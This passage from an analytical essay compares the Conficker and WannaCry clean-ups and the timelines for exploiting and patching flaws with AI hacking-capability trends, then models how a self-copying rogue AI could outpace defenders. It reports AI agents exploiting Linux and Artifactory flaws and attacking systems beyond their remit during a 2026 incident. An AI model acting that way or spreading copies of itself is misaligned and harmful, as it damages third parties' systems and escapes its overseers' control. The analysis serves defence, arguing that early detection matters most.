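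Machines infected with the Conficker worm contacted a changing list of web addresses for instructions, and a group of companies and researchers began registering those addresses first. The worm's makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, up from 250. The defenders persuaded registries around the world to help block the addresses, and the makers eventually abandoned the worm.

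The infections continued after the people behind them were no longer active. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million machines still carried Conficker six years after defenders took over its addresses. If that figure is comparable with F-Secure's, the number of infected machines had halved about every two years. National clean-up programmes had no visible effect, and the worm seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced their old Windows XP computers.

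Defenders stopped WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, much faster. Microsoft had released a fix in March 2017, two months before the worm struck on 12 May. Within hours of the attack, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address he had found in the worm's code, and the worm turned out to stop spreading whenever it could reach that address. Like the crazy ants, WannaCry had a single fatal weakness, which Hutchins found by luck. Even so, the security company Sophos was still blocking millions of WannaCry attempts a month in 2019, mostly from altered versions that ignored the address.

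Early on, each worm either lost a vital function or its makers stopped working on it, and neither worm improved after that. Defenders therefore had the easier case, a fixed attacker against a defence that kept improving, and the clean-up still took years. Conficker's makers rewrote a method that had stopped working, and a rogue AI could do the same for itself.

### How fast people exploit and fix flaws

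Attackers now often use a newly published flaw before most organisations have fixed it. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time from the release of a fix to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. The average excludes flaws that attackers used before any fix existed, which were about 70 per cent of the exploited flaws Mandiant studied for 2023.

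Defenders are much slower. Verizon's 2024 survey of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already using, and that about 8 per cent were still open after a year. The two studies cover different sets of flaws, so the 50-day difference is approximate. They also predate the agents of 2026, which can further reduce the time attackers need. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents downloaded a published attack on a recent Linux flaw, adapted it to the machine they were on and took control of that machine.

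A single diligent organisation can catch up faster. OpenAI fixed the first previously unknown flaw in Artifactory eight days after its agents began exploiting it, but only because an outage drew attention to the agents. They then found another unknown flaw. Fixing flaws one at a time helps little against an attacker that finds new ones at the same rate.

### How fast AI is improving

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete alone by the time a human expert would need. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not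 tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

The 4.7-month figure is for tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time using at most 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An attacker willing to fail more often, or to spend more on computing, could attempt longer tasks.

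At that rate, the length of task that AI can handle grows by about 30 per cent in the 55 days organisations need to fix half their critical flaws. It grows by about 40 per cent in the 70 days between a typical incident and its disclosure, so by the time the public learns what an agent did, newer agents can probably do more.

But the catch-up formula shouldn't use 4.7 months as the attacker's doubling time, because completing a task twice as long doesn't make an attacker twice as strong. Defenders can also use the same models, so if both sides followed the trend, A and D would be equal and any initial gap would stay the same. D could be longer because organisations take time to put better tools to use, but no one seems to have measured a doubling time for that. The slow decline of Conficker and the 8 per cent of flaws left open after a year suggest that many organisations would lag well behind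 the trend.

For an AI that copied itself, the delay before anyone noticed would matter even more. If its copies doubled every week, their number would grow about 2.4-fold in the nine days that OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack, 1,024-fold in 70 days, and about 3,700-fold in the 83 days before Australia heard about its portal. If strength rose in proportion to the number of copies, a defender whose strength doubled every three months would need ten years to close a 1,024-fold gap with an attacker whose strength doubled every four. Strength would probably rise less than proportionally, since extra agents add much less in Crawley and Tanaka's model. But no plausible improvement in defenders' tools would save as much time as noticing the AI in the first week.
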